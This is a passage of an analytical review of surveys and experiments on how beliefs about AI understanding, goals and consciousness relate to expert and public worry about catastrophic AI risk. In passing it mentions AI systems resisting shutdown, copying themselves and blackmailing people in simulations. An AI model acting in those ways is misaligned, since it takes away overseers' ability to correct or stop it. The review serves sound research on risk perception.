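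Respondents' written comments show other ways a low opinion of current AI can combine with worry. One did not think neural networks, including language models, could ever produce AGI, but considered it "definitely possible" to use AI where it is unsuitable, such as to control a vehicle directly. Another wrote that the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was that people who warn of it are talking only about language models. For that respondent, the danger would depend little on what today's chatbots understand.

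### Familiarity with safety ideas

Field also asked how well respondents knew four ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that intelligent agents will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their ultimate goals are. Another was scalable oversight, or methods for keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that the risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). People familiar with it were also less likely to see future AIs as mere tools (29% versus 41%). Of those who knew scalable oversight fairly well or better, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

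Field suggests from these results that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. The evidence for that is thin. The 95% interval for the correlation of −0.23 runs from about −0.40 to −0.05 with 111 respondents, and from about −0.42 to −0.02 with 83, so the true correlation could be nearly zero. A correlation of this size would also be too weak to appear as a line in Field's own network of beliefs. The 15% probably represents three or four people, because only 23% of respondents knew scalable oversight that well.

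The seven or so safety researchers may also account for most of the correlation with familiarity. As with the gender difference in the 2022 NLP survey, the group's contribution is the product of two correlations, those between being a safety researcher and each of the two answers. Field's averages imply a correlation of about −0.40 between being a safety researcher and calling the risks overstated. If the correlation between being a safety researcher and knowing about instrumental convergence is 0.5, the product is −0.20, which is nearly all of the observed correlation. The 0.5 is invented, but it is plausible because most of these people came from a safety fellowship and 70% of academics had at most heard of the idea. In that case, knowing the term would mainly show that someone belongs to a community that worries about AI.

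By the same calculation, safety researchers explain little of the link between the tool view and calling the risks overstated. Being a safety researcher has a correlation of only about −0.14 with the tool statement, so the group contributes −0.14 × −0.40, or about +0.06, to that link. It contributes about +0.13 to the link between the off switch and "overstated". Both figures are well below the 0.25 that Field required to draw a line on his chart, so the tool perspective probably isn't just a result of including the seven safety researchers. Safety researchers are also more optimistic than others that existing paradigms will produce AGI, which would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.11 between that belief and calling the risks overstated. Field's chart omits the statement on existing paradigms because it shows only the beliefs with the strongest correlations.

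Field's abstract understates how many experts had heard of instrumental convergence. It gives the figure as 21%, but that counts only those who claimed to know the concept "well" or "a fair amount". About another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the term without knowing what it meant.

Field's reading experiment could have helped to show whether learning such ideas makes people worry. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four readings and asked them to rate the nine statements before and after reading it. Three readings warned of danger: an essay by the AI researcher Stuart Russell; Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mainly about other technologies; and an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid account of the near future. The comparison reading was a *Wired* news article on preventing malicious uses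 of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the shifts were too small to distinguish from chance, and the readings had similar effects. Respondents found Russell's essay the most convincing. The experiment was too small to show much more, because about 22 people would have completed each version. If individual answers typically changed by three quarters of a point, two groups of this size would need to differ by about 0.44 points for the difference to be statistically significant, and a reading of under five minutes is unlikely to move experts that far. About a fifth of respondents had left by this stage, and those who disliked their reading may have been the most likely to leave. One respondent wrote that their reading contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

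Field interprets the small shifts as evidence that experts hold coherent worldviews. The shifts fit less well with his suggestion that sceptics lack information, although one short reading is a poor substitute for knowing a field. None of the readings included an argument for or against the claim that models understand, so the experiment cannot show what effect changing one's mind about that would have.

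### Reasons researchers gave in interviews

In the interviews that supplied Field's statements, researchers could give reasons in their own words. Gates talked with 97 machine learning researchers in February and March 2022, most of whom had submitted papers to two leading conferences the year before. Gates asked whether AI would ever be able to do all the jobs that people do and, if so, when. Gates then presented the argument that highly intelligent systems will, dangerously, fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and the argument that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off.

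About 75% of the researchers expected AI of this kind eventually, and 22% thought it would never come. Those who said "never" most often gave the reason that they couldn't see it emerging from current progress. They were also less likely to accept the argument about designers' intentions, as one would expect if a low opinion of present systems lowers people's estimates of danger.

People who accepted Gates's arguments were quite likely to expect powerful AI, but many who expected powerful AI rejected them. At some point in the conversation, 55 researchers accepted the argument about designers' intentions, and 40 did not. Only about 21 people were in the "never" group, so at least 19 of those 40 expected powerful AI or had not ruled it out. Common objections to this argument were that normal development would solve the problem, that developers would test systems before release, and that nobody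 would design a system's goals so badly. Those who rejected the argument about switching AI off most often replied that designers would avoid the incentive or that humans and other AI systems would keep watch. A researcher can raise any of these objections and still think that the systems understand a great deal.

Language researchers, whom the 2022 NLP survey covered a few months later, were among the more doubtful. None of the roughly dozen interviewed expected AGI within 50 years, and 58% did not accept the argument about designers' intentions. This may hint that the two doubts are connected, but almost the same share of computer vision researchers (57%) did not accept the argument, so language researchers were not unusual in this respect.

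These counts are rough. One person, who knew what the study was about, labelled most of the answers, and the team did not systematically check the labels. Anyone who ever called an argument valid counted as accepting it, even if they also raised objections. Gates introduced the question about powerful AI by describing GPT-3's "weirdly emergent capabilities", which may have encouraged optimism. Gates asked these questions before ChatGPT was released, and did not ask whether the systems understood language.

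Researchers who had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend, were only a little more likely than others to accept the argument about designers' intentions. This difference is smaller than Field's explanation would imply. Five or six months after the interviews, 42 of the 82 researchers who replied to a follow-up email said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The email had no question about the direction of that effect.

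### Two months of argument between sceptics and worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute study from April and May 2023. It tested whether a long discussion with well-informed opponents would change sceptics' minds, as it should if they only lacked information. The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and two were experts in relevant subjects. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

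For eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated on a private forum and held video calls in pairs, often with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Each participant estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or left almost no economy, for at least a million years.

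The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started taking AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. When the researchers asked each side to state the other's best arguments, the summaries largely matched what the other side had written. This match counts against Field's explanation, at least for people like these. But most of the sceptics were not AI researchers, and the project had selected people with firm views, so the result is weaker evidence about a typical academic who has never thought much about the subject.

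### How much of the gap came from views of current models

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for events that would bring the two sides closer together. Participants estimated the probability of each of 37 events, all but one with a 2030 deadline, and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers inferred the participants' estimates for the case where it did not. Several questions were about what AI would be able to do, and others were about whether it would behave as though it had goals of its own, but none were about whether it understands anything.

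The table gives the median answers for five of the events. Each figure is a separate median, so a row may not match any one person's answers.

| Event by 2030 | Chance according to worried side | Chance according to sceptics | Worried side's risk estimate if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches a milestone in coding | 65% | 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
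| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| AI alone writes successful academic reviews and popular apps | 20% | 5% | 21% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% |
| Researchers find evidence of misalignment | 40% | 1% | 20% / 12% | 0.25% / 0.15% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.00% / 0.10% |

The sceptics thought progress in coding and mathematics slightly more likely than the worried participants did, but it would hardly have changed their estimates. The worried participants would have dropped to 16% if the coding milestone didn't arrive, but they already expected it to, so it was of little use as a test for them either. The two sides differed far more over whether AI would show dangerous behaviour, and the sceptics said that evidence of this could change their estimates. A finding that AI could replicate itself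 and avoid shutdown would have raised the median sceptic's estimate tenfold.

The question about self-replication was also one of the best for narrowing the disagreement, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair. Part of the reason is mathematical. Someone who starts at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later moving above 1%, so no question about the near future can be expected to close much of a gap with someone at 20% or 25%. Self-replication could therefore still be an important subject despite the small percentage.

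The two groups agreed even more closely about the long run. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Most of the sceptics rejected the five-step argument's claim that no route to highly capable AI is near and still gave very low risk estimates, so those estimates could not have come mainly from thinking that AI would remain a text predictor.

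The sceptics' stated reasons support this. They argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples, and that people would probably learn to control the systems. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one sceptic who cited the limits of existing AI directly, seeing "no clear path to getting to general intelligence" from current models, and another who thought AGI was much harder than experts believed. Both comments appear under one of six arguments, that 2100 is too soon.

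So participants traced at most a small part of the gap to their views of current models. The size of that part is hard to estimate because Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask anyone to divide their disagreement by cause, and views of current models can also affect risk estimates indirectly, through expectations about timing. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, compared with 2045 for the median worried participant. The sceptics may have chosen such a late date partly because current systems did not impress them, although they also tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly.

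The two groups also disagreed less on a different question. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried participants a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. Several sceptics considered their own estimates for this century alarming. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", so a low estimate may not mean a lack of concern.

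The two sides differed more clearly over AI's goals than over its capability. The main sources of disagreement that Rosenberg and colleagues list include how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how soon AI will far surpass people, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society will respond. Their findings on goals agree with Field's result that people who expect AI to remain a tool are more likely to call the risks overstated.

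## Consciousness, mind and danger in surveys of the public and of researchers

Expecting AI to have goals is different from expecting it to be conscious. A conscious system has subjective experience. Having goals, in the sense that matters for danger, means steering events towards some outcome, as a chess program does, presumably without feeling anything. Conversely, a newborn baby presumably feels pain but understands no words and makes no plans.

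Arguments that AI will escape human control usually assume a system that pursues an outcome people would try to prevent and is good at achieving it, whether or not it has feelings. So someone who is certain that AI will never be conscious has no reason to lower their risk estimate, unless they also believe, as Searle did, that only a conscious being can have a motive worth fearing.

Consciousness could still affect how dangerous an AI system is. A system that suffers might fight harder against people who hurt it or try to switch it off, but it might also sympathise with others who suffer, as people do. People who believed that a system had feelings might also refuse to switch it off when they should. Since sympathy would reduce the danger and the other two effects would increase it, argument alone can't settle whether people who think AI is conscious will fear it more.

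### Forecasts of conscious AI

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) compared the beliefs of AI researchers and the American public. In May 2024 the team surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They also recruited 825 US adults through Prolific, an online survey platform, to match the population in sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Only 6.2% of the invited researchers took part. The invitation revealed only that the survey was about AI, so an interest in consciousness is unlikely to explain who replied.

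In the survey, a system with subjective experience is one that perceives things and has feelings, such as pleasure and pain, from its own point of view. About half of the respondents estimated the probability that such an AI system would exist by certain dates, and all respondents estimated the probability that one would never exist.

| An AI system with subjective experience... | Researchers: median | Researchers: middle half of answers | Public: median | Public: middle half of answers |
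|---|---|---|---|---|
| exists now (2024) | 1% | 0–10% | 5% | 0–25% |
| will exist in 2034 | 25% | 5–60% | 30% | 7–60% |
| will exist in 2100 | 70% | 30–95% | 60% | 24–95% |
| will never exist | 10% | 1–50% | 25% | 3–70% |

The researchers disagreed widely around these medians. A quarter put the chance for 2100 at 30% or less, and another quarter at 95% or more. The figures for "now" are also more than two years old, and *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites several recent studies finding that the public has become more willing to attribute consciousness to current technology.

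Small changes in wording produced large changes in the forecasts. When Dreksler and colleagues asked 254 of the researchers about "suffering sentient AI systems", the median probability for 2100 was 40%, compared with 70% for subjective experience. The definition of subjective experience had already mentioned pain, so putting suffering first seems to have made the researchers more sceptical.

Many people take "conscious" to mean more than having subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues asked some of the researchers and members of the public they surveyed which capacities something must have to be conscious. Among researchers, 53% chose subjective experience and 79% chose self-awareness, compared with 51% and 88% of the public. Half of the researchers and 59% of the public also chose motivation, meaning the capacity to have desires and act on them. A poll that asks whether AI is "conscious"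 would therefore partly measure whether people think it has goals. If the answers correlated with fear of AI, beliefs about its goals might explain the whole correlation.

### Intelligence, goals and experience

Dreksler and colleagues also asked for the earliest year in which at least one AI system would more likely than not have each of eight capacities. Respondents could choose 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" or "never". The table gives results for six of the capacities.

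| Capacity | Researchers: already in 2024 | Public: already in 2024 | Researchers: never | Public: never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (achieving goals in many environments) | 40% | 59% | 1% | 6% |
| Perception and awareness of the world | 41% | 25% | 2% | 18% |
| Motivation (having desires and acting on them) | 26% | 14% | 6% | 27% |
| Subjective experience | 17% | 18% | 12% | 24% |
| Positive or negative experiences, such as pleasure or pain | 11% | 6% | 21% | 47% |
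| Emotions | 6% | 5% | 26% | 52% |

The eight capacities do not include understanding language, but the answers show that people separate beliefs that public argument often mixes together. Since 59% of the public thought AI was already intelligent and only 14% thought it already had motivation, at least 45% must have thought it had intelligence but not motivation. By the same reasoning, at least 9% of researchers thought AI already had motivation but not subjective experience. Those researchers could accept an argument about AI pursuing its own goals without believing that it feels anything.

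Dreksler and colleagues found that 6% of researchers thought AI will never have motivation, while 37% of experts in Field's survey agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives. The surveys had different samples and asked different questions. Field's statement was about future AIs in general, whereas Dreksler and colleagues asked about "at least one AI system". A researcher can believe that nearly all AIs will be tools and that somebody will eventually build one with drives. One such system might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so someone who agrees with Field's statement could still think the risk is high.

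### Whether a conscious AI would be more dangerous

Respondents also judged whether AI systems with subjective experience "would be more dangerous to humanity" than systems without it. Each respondent saw a random seven of 14 statements on risk and regulation, so 263 researchers and 383 members of the public received this one. Among researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed, compared with 59% and 14% of the public. The rest chose the midpoint or "I don't know".

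Many people evidently believe that consciousness would add to the danger. But the statement describes a hypothetical system, and most respondents doubted that one existed. Agreeing with it is also compatible with almost any risk estimate. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.01% if AI never becomes conscious and at 0.1% if it does should agree strongly, because consciousness would make the danger ten times greater. Someone who puts the chance at 20% in both cases should disagree, despite being far more worried about AI.

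The answers also don't show whether people who think today's AI is conscious are more afraid of it. They might instead find it friendly. About 38% of the public and 31% of researchers agreed that AI with subjective experience would be able to behave more morally towards humanity than AI without it.

The public was more worried about conscious AI than the researchers were. Expected timing doesn't explain this difference, because the two groups' forecasts of when conscious AI will arrive did not differ significantly, and the public gave a higher probability that it will never exist.

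Nobody asked the respondents why they thought consciousness would add to the danger. They may have thought it would make AI more capable. But Dreksler and colleagues also asked which tasks an AI system would need subjective experience to do as well as a skilled human, and few people thought it was necessary for the abilities most useful for gaining power.

| Task | Researchers who think it requires experience | Public who think it requires experience |
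|---|---|---|
| Accumulating vast wealth | 10% | 20% |
| Helping to run a political campaign | 20% | 33% |
| Passing for a human in an online chat | 21% | 31% |
| Developing an important new scientific theory | 25% | 31% |
| Sentencing people fairly as a judge | 33% | 61% |
| Working as a therapist | 43% | 68% |

Most respondents, including most of the public, thought that an unconscious system could make a fortune or devise a strategy for winning votes, and that only work involving fairness or sympathy requires experience. This conflicts with a version of the five-step argument for a low risk estimate that replaces "understanding" with "consciousness". That version needs people to believe that AI can't plan competently without being conscious. A more likely reason for the answers on danger is that people expect a system that feels to want things for itself.

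Support for safeguards is a poor measure of how dangerous people think AI is. Among the public, 85% agreed that developers should introduce safeguards now against the harms and risks of AI with subjective experience, as did 68% of researchers. The statement didn't specify who might be harmed, and an experiment in the same survey suggests that some respondents had harm to the AI in mind. Respondents imagined working in 2034 at a technology company whose largest model might have subjective experience. One group read that the company had no safeguards against the model having painful experiences, another read that it had them, and a third read nothing about safeguards. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), average support for the project was about 0.9 points lower in the first group than in the third. The second and third groups did not differ significantly. People may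 have objected because the AI might suffer, or because they distrusted a company that took no care.

### The missing correlation

The published analyses never relate a person's belief that AI has subjective experience to that person's answer on danger. Dreksler and colleagues used regressions to predict people's answers, but only from age, gender, religiosity, political views and how often they used generative AI.

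AI use was the only predictor that might have linked the two beliefs, but it significantly predicted only one of them in each group. Among researchers, more frequent users expected conscious AI sooner. The median year by which they thought it 50% likely was 2055 for those who used AI once every few months and 2043 for those who used it more than once a day. Their AI use did not significantly predict their answers on danger. Among the public, frequent users were less likely to agree that conscious AI would be more dangerous, but their forecasts of when it would arrive did not differ significantly. The regressions were exploratory and did not correct for multiple tests, so some of these results may be due to chance.

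Dreksler and colleagues plan to release the survey data when a journal publishes the paper, and outsiders could then look for a link between thinking that AI is already conscious and answers about danger. Among the public, about 65 people probably gave an opinion on danger and thought that AI already had subjective experience. Their average answer would have to differ from everyone else's by about 0.3 points on the five-point scale to be distinguishable from chance. For researchers, the difference would have to be about 0.4 points. Such a difference is possible, since the public and the researchers were 0.47 points apart. It would show only that people who think AI is conscious have a different view of what consciousness adds to the danger, because the statement compares two kinds of AI without measuring how dangerous people think either is.

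A rough calculation suggests that the link with estimates of extinction would be weak even if everybody thought that consciousness made AI more dangerous. Suppose that each researcher starts from some baseline risk and adds Δ percentage points multiplied by the probability that AI becomes conscious. If nothing else connects the two beliefs, the ordinary correlation between them, calculated from the numbers rather than their ranks, is:

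r = Δ × (standard deviation of the probability of consciousness) / (standard deviation of the risk estimates)

Researchers' forecasts of AI consciousness by 2100 had a standard deviation of 0.34. Estimates of extinction risk had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points in the 2023 AI researcher survey, which covered authors from the same conferences and journal. If consciousness added 10 percentage points to the risk of extinction, the correlation between the two would be 10 × 0.34 / 23, or about 0.15. If it added 2 points, which is a large increase for someone who starts at 5%, the correlation would be 0.03, and a survey would need more than 4,000 respondents to distinguish it from zero.

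### Human-like chatbots and worry among the public

For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked 2,002 British adults in December 2025 how human-like they found chatbots and whether they worried about the risks. Of these, 70% said they were worried about the potential risks and 77% said they were enthusiastic about the possible benefits, so at least 47% felt both.

Only people who had used a chatbot more than once or twice rated how human-like it felt, on a scale from "not at all" to "completely". About 1,700 people did so, enough to detect a correlation as small as 0.05 between their ratings and their attitudes. Enock and Margetts designed their regressions to test how attitudes vary with characteristics such as age, gender and education, not with these ratings. But they have published the anonymised answers, so anyone can calculate the correlation.

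The survey answers would need careful interpretation. A person can find a conversation human-like while being certain that the system has no mind, just as readers can find characters in novels human-like while knowing they aren't real. The item on risk doesn't mention catastrophe, so someone who worries about wrong medical advice would agree with it.

The sample also has more experience of AI than the population does. It matched the country in age, gender and region, but 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. Enock and Margetts recruited people through Prolific, as Dreksler and colleagues did for their American sample, in which 90% had used generative AI. Frequent users in the American sample were less likely to think that conscious AI would be more dangerous, so if it had included the same share of non-users as the population,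 more than the 59% that Dreksler and colleagues found might have held that view.

Two other surveys cover both mind and threat. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), 119 experts and 1,100 members of the public rated statements about AI in ten years' time, including that it "has its own consciousness" and that it "considers humans as a threat". The paper's list of items gives each group's average ratings, which don't show whether the same people expect AI to be both conscious and hostile.

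*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) draws on the AIMS survey, which the Sentience Institute has run with nationally representative samples of Americans since 2021. The survey asks how much people attribute minds to AI, what they think the law should do and what they expect to happen. According to Dreksler and colleagues, a majority in that study favoured banning or discouraging the development of sentient AI. In their own survey, 31% of the public wanted governments to ban AI with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. The word "sentience" and the choice of sample might each explain some of the difference. Neither figure measures fear directly, since a person might want a ban to prevent AI from suffering.

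*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* also cites an experiment by Kneer and colleagues, in which people's willingness to blame a robot for harm depended on whether it seemed able to think about others' thoughts. People who see a mind in a machine may therefore hold it responsible for its actions, but blaming a robot for one accident is very different from expecting robots to cause a catastrophe.

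People who deny that AI is conscious can still think it dangerous to believe that it is. *AI and Consciousness* warns that people who see a mind in AI may be easier for it to manipulate, and may shift responsibility for wrongdoing onto it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has called research on the welfare of AI systems "premature, and frankly dangerous". A survey respondent with this view would firmly deny that AI is conscious and still be concerned about AI, but the concern would be about people's mistakes and might not affect their estimate of extinction risk.

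### What "it's only a program" could mean

A person who dismisses the danger because AI is "only a program" might mean that it feels nothing, wants nothing or understands nothing, or that its programmers control it. Only some of these are reasons to expect less danger. A poll that doesn't ask what respondents mean by the phrase would count all of these views together.

When asked about the eight capacities, about half of the American public thought that AI would never have emotions, and 27% thought that it would never have desires. Only 6% thought that it would never be intelligent, in the sense of being able to achieve goals in many environments. This suggests that someone who calls AI "only a program" is more likely to be denying that it has feelings than that it can get things done. Denying only that AI has feelings does not give a reason to think that it is safe.

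Respondents to the same survey also wrote down why they thought conscious AI would or would not exist, and what would convince them that a system was conscious. Dreksler and colleagues will leave these written answers out of the data they release, to protect respondents' anonymity. The multiple-choice answers are a partial substitute. Asked whether an AI system could pass for a human in an online chat without subjective experience, 64% of the public and 77% of researchers said it could. Fluency alone, however great, shouldn't convince these people that a chatbot has a mind. The 31% of the public who thought that passing for a human requires experience would have to either credit a chatbot that passes with experience or change their view of what passing requires.

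Among the public, 48% thought that what an AI system writes about its own experience is very or extremely important in deciding whether it has any, compared with 34% of researchers. Language models learn from text in which people often describe their feelings, so a model could produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Companies can also train a chatbot to claim or deny feelings, and that choice may affect how many of its users think it is conscious.

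## Experiments that change how AI is described

Some researchers have randomly given people different descriptions of AI and then asked everyone the same questions. This comes closer to testing whether calling a model a text predictor makes people worry less, which the surveys cannot show.

Critics of human-like language argue that phrases such as "the model thinks" lead people to overestimate AI and add to fears about it, for example about losing jobs. If they are right, participants in an experiment who read plainer descriptions should worry less.

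### Changing only the wording

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, collected 900 responses from US residents through Prolific between January and May 2026, seeking people with no background in computer science or AI. Each participant answered questions about AI, read a packet of three articles (seven or eight pages), and then answered more questions. Every article came with a short comprehension test. The team excluded everyone who got fewer than seven of the nine test questions right, which left 815 people.

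Four of the five packets were neutral explanations, two of language models and two of recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix or products on Amazon. For each technology, the team wrote one version that described it in human-like terms and one in plain language. They made the plain versions by replacing verbs associated with humans, so that "the model answers" became "the model outputs an answer", and by rewriting sentences to describe people using the software instead of the software acting alone.

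One sentence in the human-like packet on language models ends "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version ends "nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them". Recommendation systems are "smart engines" in one version and "complex sets of algorithms that companies use to make predictions" in the other.

The questions covered five topics: who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans may lose control of AI, whether AI will replace human workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. On loss of control, participants rated three statements on a five-point scale before reading and three different ones afterwards. The first set was mild and included the statement that people may come to rely too much on AI for important decisions. The second set was stronger and included the statement that humans may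 no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced systems.

| Packet | People | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
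| Warnings about AI | 97 | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

Agreement fell in every group, but the later statements were harder to agree with, so the drop doesn't show that the reading reassured people. The effect of the wording is the difference between the changes in two groups that read about the same technology. For language models, agreement fell 0.12 points less after the human-like version, which is the direction the critics predict. For recommendation systems, it fell 0.06 points more. Averaged across the two technologies, it fell 0.03 points less.

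### What a Bayes factor says about a null result

The p-value for language models was 0.122, which could mean that the description had no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. An ordinary significance test can't distinguish the two, so Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The null hypothesis is that the wording makes no difference. The alternative hypothesis has to specify how big the effect might be. For the five-point questions, the team used a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.5 points, which gives about a one-in-three chance of an effect larger than half a point in either direction.

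If *d* is the observed difference and *s* is its standard error, the Bayes factor in favour of the null is approximately:

BF₀₁ = √(1 + τ²/s²) × exp(−d²τ² / (2s²(s² + τ²)))

For language models, *d* is 0.12 and the p-value implies that *s* is about 0.08. The first part of the formula is then 6.3, because the alternative hypothesis spreads its probability over many large effects that did not occur. The second part is 0.33, because the observed difference was not exactly zero. Their product is about 2.1, close to the 1.94 that Hou and colleagues calculated from the full data.

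By the study's convention, a Bayes factor between ⅓ and 3 is inconclusive, one above 3 is moderate evidence and one above 10 is strong. The result for language models is inconclusive. The Bayes factor in favour of no effect was 4.88 for recommendation systems and 7.14 for both technologies combined. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should be about 88% confident in the null after seeing the combined result, but only 66% confident after seeing the result for language models alone.

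These Bayes factors depend on the alternative hypothesis. When the team halved τ to 0.25 points, the Bayes factor fell to 1.09 for language models, which favours neither hypothesis, and to 2.58 for recommendation systems, which is inconclusive. A Bayes factor of 7 is evidence against the effects assumed under the alternative, many of them large, but a small effect could easily produce the same result.

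Confidence intervals calculated from the published p-values run from about −0.08 to +0.14 points for both technologies combined, and from about −0.03 to +0.28 for language models. Human-like wording about AI in general therefore probably has little immediate effect on fear of losing control, but such wording about language models could still raise it by a quarter of a point.

The result for language models is harder to interpret because the two groups may have differed in more than what they read. The team excluded 19% of the people who read the plain version for failing the comprehension test, compared with 12.5% for the human-like version. Before reading anything, the remaining readers of the plain version also had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society (1.84 versus 2.20). However, the two groups started with similar views on control, and comparing changes in their views removes any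 constant difference between them.

Some edits removed information as well as human-like wording. In the human-like version, a researcher works on how to "stop a hypothetical superintelligence from going rogue". In the plain version, he works on "predictable and reliable outcomes from very advanced AI models". Only readers of the human-like version learn that experts worry about AI escaping control. This could explain the difference of 0.12 points, if it is real.

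### Warnings moved people more than wording did

The fifth packet served to check whether a single reading session could change opinions at all. It contained extracts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and Anthropic's research on models that blackmailed people in simulations. According to one extract, AI's abilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

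The warnings lowered the average rating of AI's impact on society by 0.40 points, with a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change. They lowered confidence in safety testing by 0.32 points, with a Bayes factor of 37. Readers of the four neutral packets became slightly more positive on both questions.

On loss of control, Hou and colleagues compared people's answers before and after the warnings and found inconclusive evidence of a change (Bayes factor 0.68). But the statements at the end were stronger, which would have lowered agreement whatever people read. Comparing the groups avoids this problem. Agreement fell by 0.14 points after the warnings, about 0.35 after the language model packets and about 0.72 after the recommendation system packets. The warnings left people roughly 0.2 points more worried than the language model packets (interval about 0.03 to 0.4) and 0.6 points more worried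 than the recommendation system packets.

In the same comparison, people who read about language models ended up about 0.37 points more worried about control than people who read about recommendation systems, whichever wording they saw. One of the later statements was that AI may "act in ways that are not fully understood by anyone", and both language model packets contained an article on how little researchers understand these models. The information readers received seems to have mattered much more than the wording.

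### Understanding was not what changed

Hou and colleagues' human-like version described a model as something that "can understand and generate text", while their plain version described a program for analysing and generating it. The plain version never denied that language models understand, so it would not have contradicted someone who already thought that ChatGPT understands English. The researchers did not set out to test deflationary claims.

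The survey also had no question about understanding, so there is no direct measure of whether the wording changed readers' views on it. Before and after reading, participants in a writing task described a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and a language model counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. The two language model packets had the same effect on this count, with a Bayes factor of 18 for no difference. If the wording didn't change how people described a chatbot, it may not have changed what they thought a chatbot was. The null result on control would then be weak evidence about what happens when someone does change their mind about understanding.

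The study was also short. Participants spent an average of 38 minutes on the whole task, whereas people come across phrases such as "the AI decided" for years, and Hou and colleagues leave open the possibility that repeated exposure matters. Participants did not give a probability of catastrophe, and the closest statements were about what "may" happen. They were also not AI researchers, whose opinions may be harder to change.

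### Wording and trust

Two earlier experiments also found that wording had little effect, but they measured trust and blame. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga, Emily Bender and colleagues invented 16 AI products and wrote a human-like and a plain description of each. Their 954 participants saw the products in pairs, one described each way, and chose the one they would trust more. They chose the product with the human-like description 51% of the time, both when thinking of their own use and when asked which product would give its users better results.

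Preferences varied by product around that average. People preferred human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants, but in the first of the two studies they preferred plain descriptions of drones when choosing for themselves. With this many comparisons, a few differences are likely to arise by chance. The pattern for recommendation systems is less likely to be due to chance because it appeared again, though more weakly, in the second study, which used a different kind of human-like language.

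Participants' comments suggest that they were thinking about the dangers of the products, not of the wording. Many distrusted both products and chose the one that could do less damage. One person said they would sooner trust AI to transport goods than to transport people. Because everyone had to pick one of the two products, their choices can't show whether human-like wording makes people more or less worried about AI as a whole.

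In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025), 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judged three situations involving AI that assists drivers. The label had no detectable effect on how much they blamed the AI or held it accountable, or on their confidence in using it. Readers of the "trustworthy" guidelines agreed more that such AI cares about people's well-being, but they had read in those guidelines that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether the AI would refrain from abusing its advantage over users, the question closest to perceived danger.

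People's trust in an AI product is a poor measure of how much catastrophic risk they expect from AI. Someone can trust a navigation system completely and still fear what a much more capable AI might do. Someone who refuses to use a chatbot because it makes mistakes might also think those mistakes show it isn't capable enough to be dangerous.

### Changing what the AI can do

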